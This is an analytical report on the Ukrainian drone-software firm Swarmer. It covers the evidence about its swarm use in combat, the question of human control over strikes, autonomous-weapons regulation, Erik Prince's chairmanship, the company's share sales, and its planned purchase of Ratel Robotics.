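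Some later summaries made the evidence sound stronger. *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls coordinated swarms a "battlefield staple" and attributes the line "You set the target and they do the rest" to the officer. The Journal's report attributes almost the same words to Kupriienko, so the officer probably never said them.

### From three drones to 690

Kupriienko has given much larger numbers for what the software could do. In October 2025, he told Euromaidan Press that one operator could potentially control 20 drones or more, but that "in practice, the numbers are lower so far". A month earlier, he had told Defense One that he wanted to increase the size of a single swarm to hundreds of drones. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), a newsletter that draws on several interviews with him, reports that one swarm can include up to 690 drones, split into groups by task.

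| Drones in one group | Basis for the number |
|---|---|
| 3 | Usual combat use, according to the officer |
| 8 | Largest combat use the officer reported, by other units |
| 10 or more | Small attack drones, which Swarmer was still bringing into operational use in spring 2026 |
| 20 or more | What Kupriienko said one operator could potentially control |
| 25 | Largest test that Kupriienko reported to the Journal |
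| More than 100 | Test that Swarmer was preparing in September 2025 |
| 690 | Stated maximum |

The stated maximum is 86 times the largest group the officer reported in combat. It is the number of drones the software is designed to accommodate, and designing for that number is much easier than getting that many drones to cooperate under fire.

Communication becomes harder as a swarm grows. Kupriienko defines a swarm as a group in which every member knows everything about all the others and there is no leader whose loss would stop the rest. Three drones form three pairs, eight form 28, 25 form 300, and 690 form 237,705. Engineers can avoid sending a separate message for every pair, for example by letting each drone broadcast to all its neighbours at once or by dividing the swarm into groups, as Swarmer does. But a network that works well with three drones may still fail with thirty, so the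 network overload the officer described is more than an early fault.

Kupriienko told Euromaidan Press that the main limit is the work on the ground, because people still have to carry, prepare and check each drone, and software doesn't remove that work. If a team of two took ten minutes to prepare a drone, it would need more than three hours to get 20 ready. Ten such teams could do it in 20 minutes. The reduction from nine people to three that the officer described applies to the crew that plans and flies a mission, and may not include everyone who builds bombs, charges batteries and drives the aircraft to the launch site.

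Price is another brake, as the Journal noted, because Ukraine loses drones in huge numbers.

### What officials and researchers reported in 2026

Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher, told the Journal in 2025 that the Ukrainian attacks fell short of a full swarm, though "even a small level of autonomous teaming would be impressive". In a 2026 commentary for RUSI, he wrote that armies had demonstrated swarms in live-fire trials but had not used them "on any meaningful scale" on Ukraine's battlefields. He prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform" for the current technology.

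Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, told the defence publisher Janes in July that "swarming software exists, but it is not combat proven yet". According to *Still significant limits on UAV swarms* (Rozouvan, 2026), he was discussing Russia's abilities and defined swarming as several drones coordinating to strike a target without an operator's involvement. Swarmer's missions fall outside that definition because an operator sets the task. His remark is therefore consistent with the officer's account of three-drone attacks, though it counts against any suggestion that 100,000 missions have proved fully autonomous swarms in combat.

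Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an opinion piece on a Ukrainian military news site, defines a swarm much as Kupriienko does, as drones that share information and replan as a group after losses, not just fly together. By this standard, Swarmer's software has "elements of real swarm behavior", but neither Ukraine nor Russia has used swarms on a large scale. The article mentions groups of three, eight and 25 drones, the same numbers as the Journal, so it probably repeats that report.

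Ukraine's defence ministry published the clearest official evidence, *Multi-drone control*, in November 2026, though it concerns cargo flights. It describes a system that plans collision-free routes for a whole group of drones after an operator marks an area on a map. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between them with a click and takes manual control only in the last minutes. The Da Vinci Wolves battalion was among the first to use the method systematically for supply missions, and its deliveries doubled within a month.

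The ministry did not give the starting number, and more drones or better weather may have helped. It also did not name the software's maker, which could be one of Swarmer's competitors. Still, the account shows that one operator can handle several drones near the front, and that in late 2026 the ministry saw this as a technology to scale up. Other uses were less advanced; RBC-Ukraine's *One operator, multiple drones* (2026) reported in April that several Ukrainian companies were still developing groups of interceptor drones.

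Researchers and senior officials can tell whether a tactic has become common across the front, which an officer in one unit can't. But they may miss a small number of attacks, and officials have reasons to keep successful methods quiet. Kupriienko's own assessment in spring 2026 was close to theirs. Kryzhanivska reports that he said cooperative autonomy was not yet widespread.

These accounts can all be true if units often use Swarmer's software, sometimes fly small coordinated groups with it, and have never fought with a swarm of dozens. A random sample of Swarmer's flight records would test this better than more interviews. For each mission, the records would need to show how many drones took part, which steps the software carried out without a pilot, and whether the mission succeeded.

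### Who decides to strike

Swarmer has consistently said that people keep authority over lethal force. Kupriienko told Euromaidan Press that the system can cancel a task or change the target, but that "the final decision to strike remains with the person". Mind.ua reported the same rule in its early interview with the founders, and Fink and Westlake write that the operator confirms the target and decides whether to engage. Kyiv Post reported that the software requires a human for all life-or-death decisions. These descriptions all appear to come from the company, and they don't make clear exactly what the person approves.

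According to the Journal's report, the operator gives the drones a zone to search and a command to engage once they spot an enemy position, and the drones then determine when to release the bombs and which of them does it. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes a later approval, in which the operator orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video. Fink described a similar process to investors. Both accounts may be accurate for different missions or versions of the software, but the difference matters because an operator who approves a search, rather than a target seen on screen, has to trust the software to recognise the right thing.

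Even when the target is visible, one approval can cover a lot of force. Two bombers with 25 bombs each could make 50 separate drops after a single approval, although "human in the loop" usually means that a person must approve each use of lethal force. If a wounded soldier in the trench tried to surrender after the first bomb, an operator who had to approve every drop would have a chance to stop the second. An operator who had approved the trench as a whole would have to be watching, notice the surrender and get an abort order through in time.

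In an interview that Kryzhanivska quotes, Kupriienko also imagines giving drones broader permission, with ten of them sent to find and strike tanks or electronic warfare systems somewhere in a set area. He says the drones "operate within predefined priorities" and compares this to a "kill box", a military term for an area in which forces may attack targets without further clearance. He says the person who assigns the task remains responsible for making sure that there are no civilians in the area, just as with rocket artillery.

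The comparison with artillery is partly fair. Gunners routinely fire at places they can't see, and their commanders answer for the choice of target. But a rocket lands soon after the order and doesn't choose between objects on the ground. If drones search an area for 15 minutes, a civilian car travelling at 40 km/h can cover 10 kilometres in that time and could enter the area after the commander has judged it clear. The result also depends on whether the software can tell a tank from a tractor, and the commander is responsible for that choice without seeing it made.

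Kupriienko's accounts also leave some doubt about whether an operator can stop an attack. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the operator can abort a mission. Kryzhanivska paraphrases Kupriienko as saying that a human can intervene when something goes wrong with one drone, but that with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". He may have meant that nobody can correct dozens of drones one by one, in which case a single order could still recall them all. That order needs a working radio link, and so does a request for fresh approval when the system changes the target. Kupriienko did not explain to Euromaidan Press what a drone does if it finds a new target while jamming blocks its link. It could wait, return, or rely on the original permission, but the last option would break the rule he described.

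### Approval under pressure

Critics of autonomous weapons worry that a person may approve strikes without really judging them. TechCentral published an interview with Kupriienko that described a system where a human steps in only to approve automated strikes. In it, he said that people have almost no chance of managing a swarm of 10 or 20 drones. He meant this as a reason to automate the flying, but someone who can't manage 20 drones may also struggle to check 20 targets. If each of the 20 drones proposed one target every two minutes, the operator would have six seconds for each decision.

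People under time pressure tend to accept a computer's suggestion, especially if it has usually been right. Psychologists call this automation bias. It would matter most when human approval is supposed to help, such as when the vehicle is unusual or the image is blurred. An operator might approve 50 correct suggestions and stop looking closely before the first wrong one.

Short training could add to the problem. Kupriienko told Euromaidan Press that someone just out of school could master the system in half an hour, while an experienced pilot would need a few hours because pilots ask many "what if?" questions. Half an hour may be enough to learn the interface, but judging whether a figure in a night-time video is a soldier takes other skills. The pilots' questions suggest that they know how much can go wrong.

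With three drones, one video feed and a known trench, an operator has far more time to decide than in the example with 20, so the worry is more serious for the swarms Swarmer wants to build than for the attacks the officer described. No published figures show how long Swarmer's operators take to decide.

Fink and Westlake also warn that autonomy does not make up for unreliable information and "can accelerate the consequences". Once drones enter defended airspace and lose communications, they write, there may be little chance to correct a mistake. They want NATO to define how accurate, recent and well verified information must be before an autonomous system acts on it. Such a standard would improve what the operator knows before a mission without giving the operator more time during it.

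Kupriienko accepts that a mistake by one drone could lead to others, according to Kryzhanivska. He said Swarmer borrows its approach to testing from self-driving cars, which is to reduce the error rate and then trace every remaining error to its cause so that it doesn't happen again. That is sensible engineering, but unlike most drivers, an enemy disguises itself to fool the system and will change its disguises when they stop working.

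### The military case for autonomy

Jamming is the strongest argument for letting drones act on their own. If a person had to approve every strike at the last moment, an enemy could prevent strikes by jamming the operator's link, without shooting anything down. Ukrainian crews would then lose drones and have to send more, at more risk to themselves.

Drones can often keep communicating with one another after losing contact with the operator, because they are closer to one another than to the operator. In open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a drone receives a signal 625 times as strong from a transmitter 200 metres away as from one of the same power five kilometres away. This advantage of short-range links, which the Journal's report mentions, also means that a group may still be able to coordinate an attack when its operator can no longer see or stop it.

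*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. If two in ten drones hit their targets when flown manually, six to eight would with autonomous navigation. The paper also reports that software can recognise and lock on to targets about a kilometre away in combat, and that it helps crews whose judgement suffers from fatigue and stress. The software can detect some decoys that fool people, but it needs constant new data as the enemy adapts.

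These findings support autonomy in flying more than autonomy in choosing targets. A person can select a tank in the video before the link fails, and the drone can then reach it through jamming. This keeps most of the gain in accuracy. This method works less well when the target moves out of sight or when nobody has found it yet, which is when Swarmer's searching groups would be most useful.

The case for the technology also rests on manpower, because Russia can put far more soldiers into the field and Ukraine gains a lot if one crew can do the work of three. The officer told the Journal that the technology frees people for other tasks. Requiring a separate person to approve each drone's strike would lose some of that saving, but having one operator approve strikes for a group of three would not necessarily do so.

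### Rules in Washington and Geneva

According to the Journal's report, as published by To Vima, current rules of engagement require the United States and its allies to keep a person in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The Pentagon's general policy on weapons design is less strict. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require human approval of every strike.

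The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use in the field. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous and normally doesn't need that approval. Swarmer's software could fit either category, depending on whether the operator selects a particular trench or only an area to search. The directive binds the US military, so it matters for Swarmer's American sales but not for how Ukrainian units use the software.

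The general laws of war require Ukrainian commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians whatever weapon they use. No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, though governments have discussed one for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers.

The latest attempt came at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through the meeting, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), issued on 18 November, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to act now to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. A purely nominal approval would not meet that standard, but governments have not agreed how much time, information or power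 to intervene an operator would need.

The convention works by consensus, so even a large majority can't impose new rules. On 20 November the conference ended without agreement to negotiate a new protocol, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Government experts will continue drafting rules until 2028 and will recommend whether to make them legally binding.

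## Erik Prince's role, later share sales and acquisitions

Swarmer raised more money from new share sales in the six months after its IPO than from the IPO itself. It also took a stake in an air defence company founded by Swarmer's chairman, Erik Prince, and agreed to buy a ground robot maker with more employees than Swarmer. Prince has been the public face of much of this expansion.

### How Prince joined

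Prince, a former US Navy SEAL, founded Blackwater in the late 1990s. It grew quickly after 2001 on US government contracts, including one to guard American diplomats in Iraq. Prince sold the company in 2010.

Erik Prince's link with Swarmer was only a rumour until the company's IPO filings confirmed it, according to Anisimova's *Blackwater Founder Erik Prince Joins Ukrainian Drone Software Startup* (2026). Swarmer appointed him non-executive chairman to help develop its business. A non-executive chairman leads the board, which hires and supervises the managers, but does not run the company day to day.

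Prince's name drew attention that the founders' names would not have. In *Erik Prince Files for IPO with Battle-Tested AI Drone Company Swarmer*, Banks presented the offering as Prince's, although Serhii Kupriienko and Alex Fink had started the company almost three years earlier. Banks also quotes Prince's statement in the filing that AI and cheap drones were shifting the balance in war "from hardware alone to the intelligence, coordination and software".

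In a June letter to shareholders, he set out a plan to broaden the business by buying or working with companies whose products had already proved themselves in battle. According to *Swarmer scoops up UGV maker Ratel Robotics* (Smith and Lunden, 2026), he argued that Swarmer could give Ukrainian defence companies capital and foreign customers, making them less dependent on orders from Ukraine.

Kupriienko stepped down as global chief executive at the end of July, four months after the IPO. He no longer has an executive role but is due to stay on the board until 2029. Nobody replaced him, so Fink, the president and US chief executive, is now the most senior manager. Kupriienko's departure also matters for the product, because he had been the main public source on how the software works and what its limits are.

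### The Baghdad killings and the business in China

On 16 September 2007, Blackwater guards working for the US State Department opened fire in Nisour Square, a traffic circle in Baghdad. Iraqi authorities counted 17 civilians dead, and FBI investigators concluded that at least 14 of the killings were unjustified. In 2014 a jury in Washington convicted four of the guards, one of murder and three of manslaughter. An appeals court threw out the murder conviction, but another jury convicted the same man of murder in 2018. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

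Prince ran Blackwater at the time. Two weeks after the shooting, he told Congress that, based on what was known then, the guards had acted appropriately. Prosecutors never charged him over the shooting.

The case is relevant to Swarmer because the company asks armies to trust that people will stay responsible for what its software does. Kupriienko responds to the risk of civilian deaths by saying that whoever assigns the task remains accountable. At Blackwater, the first verdict against men who had fired the weapons themselves took seven years, and the pardons then cancelled the sentences. A government wary of autonomous weapons could reasonably ask Swarmer's chairman what he learned from the case.

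From 2014 Prince chaired Frontier Services Group, a logistics and security company listed in Hong Kong, whose largest shareholder was the Chinese state-owned conglomerate CITIC. In 2019 the company announced a plan for a training centre in Xinjiang, the region where China had detained large numbers of Uyghurs. It then withdrew the announcement, which it said it had published by mistake, and a spokesman for Prince said Prince had known nothing about the plan. Prince left the board in 2021. In June 2023 the US Commerce Department added Frontier Services Group to its list of companies subject to export restrictions, in a batch of additions that it linked partly to the training of Chinese military pilots.

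The restrictions came two years after Prince left and do not apply to him or to Swarmer. But Swarmer wants to sell to the US military, which tries to keep Chinese parts out of its drones, so Prince, as chairman, is likely to face questions about his seven years at a company part-owned by the Chinese state.

Swarmer's September announcement of the ground-robot deal included a long list of risks, among them sanctions, export controls, reliance on government customers and the possible loss of key personnel (Swarmer, 2026). The list does not mention Prince's past or his other businesses.

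### What he may be worth to Swarmer

A small company selling to armed forces needs introductions, and Prince has spent almost thirty years dealing with defence officials. He also gives Swarmer access to American politics. His sister, Betsy DeVos, was education secretary in Trump's first administration, and Anisimova describes Prince as associated with the MAGA movement. These political ties could help Swarmer in Washington but hurt it in European capitals, where it also plans to expand.

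Erik Prince's name probably attracted some investors, but it cannot account for the first-day jump, because his role was public in the filings weeks before Swarmer priced its shares at $5.

The best evidence that Prince's contacts are worth money to Swarmer would be orders from governments outside Ukraine, large enough to show up in its revenue, which was less than $240,000 in the first half of 2026. So far, his influence is easier to see in the company's acquisitions.

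### Selling new shares at the market price

The IPO brought Swarmer only about $14.7 million after costs. It had to sell more shares to benefit from the later rise in its share price.

In June 2026 Swarmer set up an equity line, an agreement to sell new shares to a broker bit by bit at close to the market price. The broker, Lucid Capital Markets, also underwrote the IPO. Swarmer can sell Lucid up to 3 million shares, with at most 250,000 in each purchase, at 98% of the day's average price.

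If the shares trade at an average of $40 on the day of a sale, Lucid pays $39.20 each, and a purchase of 250,000 shares brings Swarmer $9.8 million. That is two-thirds of what Swarmer kept from its IPO, for about 7% as many shares as it sold then. Lucid can resell the shares to other investors, and would make $200,000 if it sold them at $40.

| Price | Swarmer receives for 250,000 shares | Shares needed to raise $10 million |
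|---|---|---|
| $5 (IPO, after the underwriter's 6% fee) | $1.2 million | 2,128,000 |
| $9.85 (mid-October) | $2.4 million | 1,036,000 |
| $40 (example) | $9.8 million | 255,000 |
| $60.32 (close on 9 June) | $14.8 million | 169,000 |

Each sale dilutes existing shareholders, meaning it reduces the percentage of the company they own. In the example, if Swarmer had 12 million shares before the sale, someone with 120,000 of them would have owned 1% of the company. After the sale, there would be 12.25 million shares, and the same holding would be 0.98%.

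A smaller portion can still be worth more, because the company now has an extra $9.8 million. If the business was really worth $10 a share, or $120 million, it is worth $129.8 million after the sale, which is about $10.60 a share. The old shareholders have gained 60 cents a share at the expense of whoever paid $40. If the business was worth $60 a share, they have lost about 42 cents a share. Selling stock this way helps existing owners most when the market price is too high, and a management that thought its shares were cheap would have good reason to wait.

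Quartr reports that Swarmer had raised $26.8 million through the equity line by 10 August, about a third of it before the end of June. In about two months, the company had raised 1.8 times the net proceeds of its IPO.

Swarmer probably sold few shares to raise the money. The stock closed at $41.79 on 18 June and at just under $40 the day before the August results. If Swarmer received an average of $40 a share, it sold about 670,000 shares, roughly a fifth of the number sold in the IPO. Raising the same sum at the IPO price would have taken 5.7 million shares. The 2% discount cost Swarmer about $550,000, proportionally far less than the costs of the IPO.

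The sales may also have pushed the price down. A full purchase of 250,000 shares equals more than half of the Swarmer shares traded on 14 May. If Lucid resold that many on a similar day, it would need many buyers quickly, and investors tend to offer less for a stock when they expect more shares to be sold. The price fell by almost a third in the days after Swarmer filed for the equity line, which fits this explanation, but the stock had just risen so fast that it might have fallen anyway.

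The equity line would raise much less for Swarmer at autumn prices. If about 2.3 million shares remain, selling them all would have raised about $138 million at the 9 June price but only about $22 million at the mid-October price. Swarmer used about $7 million in cash in the second quarter. To raise that much, it would have to sell about 180,000 shares at $40 but 725,000 at $9.85, which is close to 5% of the company every three months. Those sales would also add to the supply of stock while the price was already weak.

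### Interceptors and Vectus

Swarmer's first step beyond coordinating attack and reconnaissance drones was a May 2026 project involving interceptors, which are drones that destroy other drones in the air. Ukraine needs large numbers of them because Russia sends long-range attack drones in waves, and a conventional missile can cost many times as much as the drone it shoots down. Coordination software can help by keeping two interceptors from chasing the same target while another drone gets through.

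Swarmer (2026) announced on 21 August that it and Prince were forming a separate company, Vectus Air Defense Systems, to protect critical infrastructure. According to Stock Analysis, Swarmer is a founding partner with a 20% stake.

Smith and Lunden describe Vectus as Prince's company but do not say who owns the other 80%. Ownership matters because Prince chairs Swarmer's board, and the two companies' interests could conflict whenever they do business with each other.

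Prince could profit from a deal that hurts Swarmer, the company he chairs. If Swarmer licensed its software to Vectus for $1 million less than it would charge anyone else, it would recover $200,000 of that through its stake in Vectus. Swarmer's shareholders would lose the remaining $800,000 to Vectus's other owners. If Prince held half of Vectus and 5% of Swarmer (invented figures), he would gain $500,000 on the first holding and lose $40,000 on the second.

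The two companies could also compete for the same work. If a government asks Prince for help protecting its power stations, he could pass the contract to Swarmer, whose shareholders would get all the profit, or to Vectus, in which case they would get a fifth.

The arrangement could still be fair to Swarmer. A young company may do better with a fifth of a well-funded air defence business than with all of one it can't afford to build, and Vectus could become a large customer for Swarmer's software. Directors with no interest in Vectus can protect shareholders by negotiating the terms without Prince. Nasdaq requires a listed company's audit committee, or another independent group of directors, to review such transactions, and SEC rules require the company to disclose all but the smallest. Shareholders would need to know the price of any licence, what Swarmer gave for its 20%, and which company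 gets first choice of new air defence contracts.

### The agreement to buy Ratel Robotics

On 10 September Swarmer agreed to buy Ratel Robotics, a Kyiv company that has made unmanned ground vehicles, or UGVs, since 2023. Soldiers use them to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay and clear mines, and deliver explosives. The price was "up to $224 million", most of which depends on future results and on Swarmer's share price.

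secwatch.observer gives the parts of the price. The sellers would receive some cash and shares when the deal closes, and more of both if Ratel meets targets from 2026 to 2028. Subtracting the cash from $224 million leaves $209.6 million for almost 5.5 million shares, or about $38.20 each, which was close to the market price at the time. The table below also values the same shares at the mid-October price of $9.85.

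| Payment | Cash | Shares | Value at $38.20 a share | Value at $9.85 a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At closing | $7.2 million | 1,064,942 | $47.9 million | $17.7 million |
| If Ratel meets every target | $7.2 million | 4,422,125 | $176.1 million | $50.8 million |
| Total | $14.4 million | 5,487,067 | $224.0 million | $68.4 million |

Almost four-fifths of the headline price depends on the targets, so Swarmer would pay less if Ratel misses them, and the sellers have a reason to keep working hard after the sale. The sellers include Taras Ostapchuk, Ratel's founder, who would stay on as chief executive and report to Fink.

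The sellers take most of the risk of a falling share price. If the number of shares is fixed, the package lost more than two-thirds of its value within about five weeks of the announcement. The sellers may want better terms before closing, unless the agreement already compensates them for the fall. Swarmer's shareholders risk dilution. Based on October's count of 15.6 million shares, the sellers would own about 6% of the enlarged company at closing and up to 26% if Ratel met all its targets.

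That is large enough to need a shareholder vote, which Nasdaq generally requires when a buyer issues new stock equal to 20% or more of its existing shares for an acquisition. The deal also needs clearance from Ukraine's competition authority. Swarmer expected to close it in the fourth quarter of 2026 and still described it as pending in a November update (Swarmer, 2026).

### What Ratel would bring

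Ratel has signed $86 million of contracts in 2026, about 277 times Swarmer's 2025 revenue. It has more than 300 employees, compared with about 200 at Swarmer. LB.ua (2026) reports that Swarmer plans to expand in Ukraine after the purchase and use Ratel's technology in ground and aerial systems.

The market for ground robots is growing quickly. *Swarmer buys Ukrainian combat robot manufacturer Ratel Robotics* cites defence ministry figures showing that ground robots carried out more than 25,000 supply and evacuation missions in August. The total for 2026 was about 112,000, so if that count ran to the end of August, the month's figure was almost twice the monthly average.

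Swarmer says Ratel's products accounted for about 37% of the 11 billion hryvnias, or $247 million, that Ukraine's defence procurement agency spent on ground-robot contracts between 1 January and 18 April. That is about $91 million, slightly more than the $86 million of contracts Ratel had reported for the year by September. Sales of Ratel's vehicles through other companies, or differences in how taxes were counted, may explain the gap. But if both figures are roughly right, Ratel won most of its 2026 orders by mid-April and added few in the next five months.

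Both figures also show how much Ratel depends on one buyer. Swarmer has already lost its own largest customer, and Ratel's largest customer would be a government whose needs change with the war. Ratel is in talks with several NATO countries under Build With Ukraine, a programme for producing Ukrainian weapons abroad. Its two main models have NATO stock numbers, which identify them in the alliance's supply catalogues, and the company says its production is certified to a NATO quality standard. The stock numbers and certification make it easier for an army to order the vehicles, but they don't commit any army to buying them.

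Swarmer's announcement does not give Ratel's revenue or profit. Ratel earns revenue from a vehicle contract only as it builds and delivers the vehicles. Orders worth $86 million could be very profitable or barely cover parts and wages.

The $224 million price for Ratel looks modest next to the valuation of Swarmer's own shares. Swarmer would pay 2.6 times Ratel's 2026 contracts, while the stock market valued Swarmer at about 2,000 times its revenue over the previous twelve months, based on 15.6 million shares at $38.20 each. Swarmer was offering its highly valued stock as payment for a business with far more orders than its own. The purchase would use only $7.2 million of cash at closing, less than a third of what the equity line had already raised.

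Fink sees this as something Swarmer can offer other companies too. He told Demaitre (2026), in *Swarmer to acquire Ukrainian UGV maker Ratel Robotics for up to $224M*, that fast-growing manufacturers need money to buy parts before they are paid, and that Swarmer can raise it on the American stock market. He also said that Swarmer offers them a "marketing machine" and sales teams on three continents, while Ratel has no salespeople and sells because combat units ask for its vehicles. Judging by the accounts, Ratel has still been much better at selling than Swarmer. Fink added that every company he knew of in the sector had grown more than fivefold in 2026, but Swarmer's own revenue fell 5% in the first half.

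Smith and Lunden name several groups besides Swarmer that are buying Ukrainian defence companies, including the drone maker Vyriy Industries, which has bought or invested in five. Swarmer's advantage over them was its highly valued stock, listed in New York, but much of that advantage disappeared in the autumn.

### From supplying manufacturers to competing with them

Swarmer's main argument in its prospectus was that it sold only software and could license that software to rival drone makers. Because Swarmer didn't make drones, manufacturers could share their designs with it without helping a competitor.

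In the standard company description at the end of the Ratel announcement, Swarmer still said that it "is not a drone manufacturer". Two months later, it said it intended to sell complete systems directly to customers. *Swarmer to Acquire Ratel Robotics for Up to $224 Million*, published on the investor site Channelchek, notes that the deal would add manufacturing and government contracts to a company that had been valued for its software.

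The conflict is limited at first because most existing customers make aircraft and Ratel makes ground vehicles. But Ratel is also developing two types of aerial drone. A manufacturer that gives Swarmer its flight controls and test data for a new model would be giving them to the owner of a potential rival. Swarmer could keep its customers' data from Ratel, which would remain a separate subsidiary, but customers would have to trust it to do so. Auterion, which sells similar software, could use this concern to win them over.

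The technical argument for the deal is that ground robots could carry drones close to the front and launch them there. Fink told Demaitre that this would let units set up drones fast enough to use swarms of up to 690, the maximum his software supports. This addresses what Kupriienko considered the main limit on swarm size, the work of carrying and preparing each drone by hand.

A robot could carry the drones and keep crews further from danger, but people would still have to arm, charge and load them. If one vehicle carried ten drones, launching 690 would take 69 vehicles, each of which would be a target. Launching eight or ten drones from one vehicle is a more realistic first use, and would match or exceed the largest group the Ukrainian officer reported in combat. Fink said Swarmer can't plan how to combine the products until the deal is approved, so these uses are still only ideas.

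Swarmer could have tested it without buying a manufacturer. Its software is supposed to work on any company's machines, and Swarmer already adapts the software to other makers' drones in weeks or months. A licence or a joint project with Ratel would have cost less and left Swarmer neutral. Buying Ratel makes more sense as a way to get direct contact with military buyers and revenue that does not depend on licence activations.

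Direct costs would take a larger share of Ratel's revenue, however, because vehicles need motors, batteries, steel and people to assemble them. Swarmer expects to keep about 80% of its software revenue after direct costs. If Ratel kept 20%, its $86 million of contracts would leave $17.2 million, the same as $21.5 million of software sales. That would be a large improvement on Swarmer's present results, but Ratel's overheads would also have to be paid from it.

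The combined company would also be mainly a maker of ground robots. If Swarmer earned $2 million from licences in a year when Ratel delivered all $86 million of its orders, vehicles would account for about 98% of sales. Investors usually pay much less for a dollar of hardware revenue than for a dollar of software revenue, because hardware costs more to produce and is harder to scale.

Swarmer's software business still depends on drone makers such as Meta Bureau, which has $10.4 million of upgrade options. Meta Bureau would have to decide whether to use them knowing that Swarmer plans to sell complete systems of its own.
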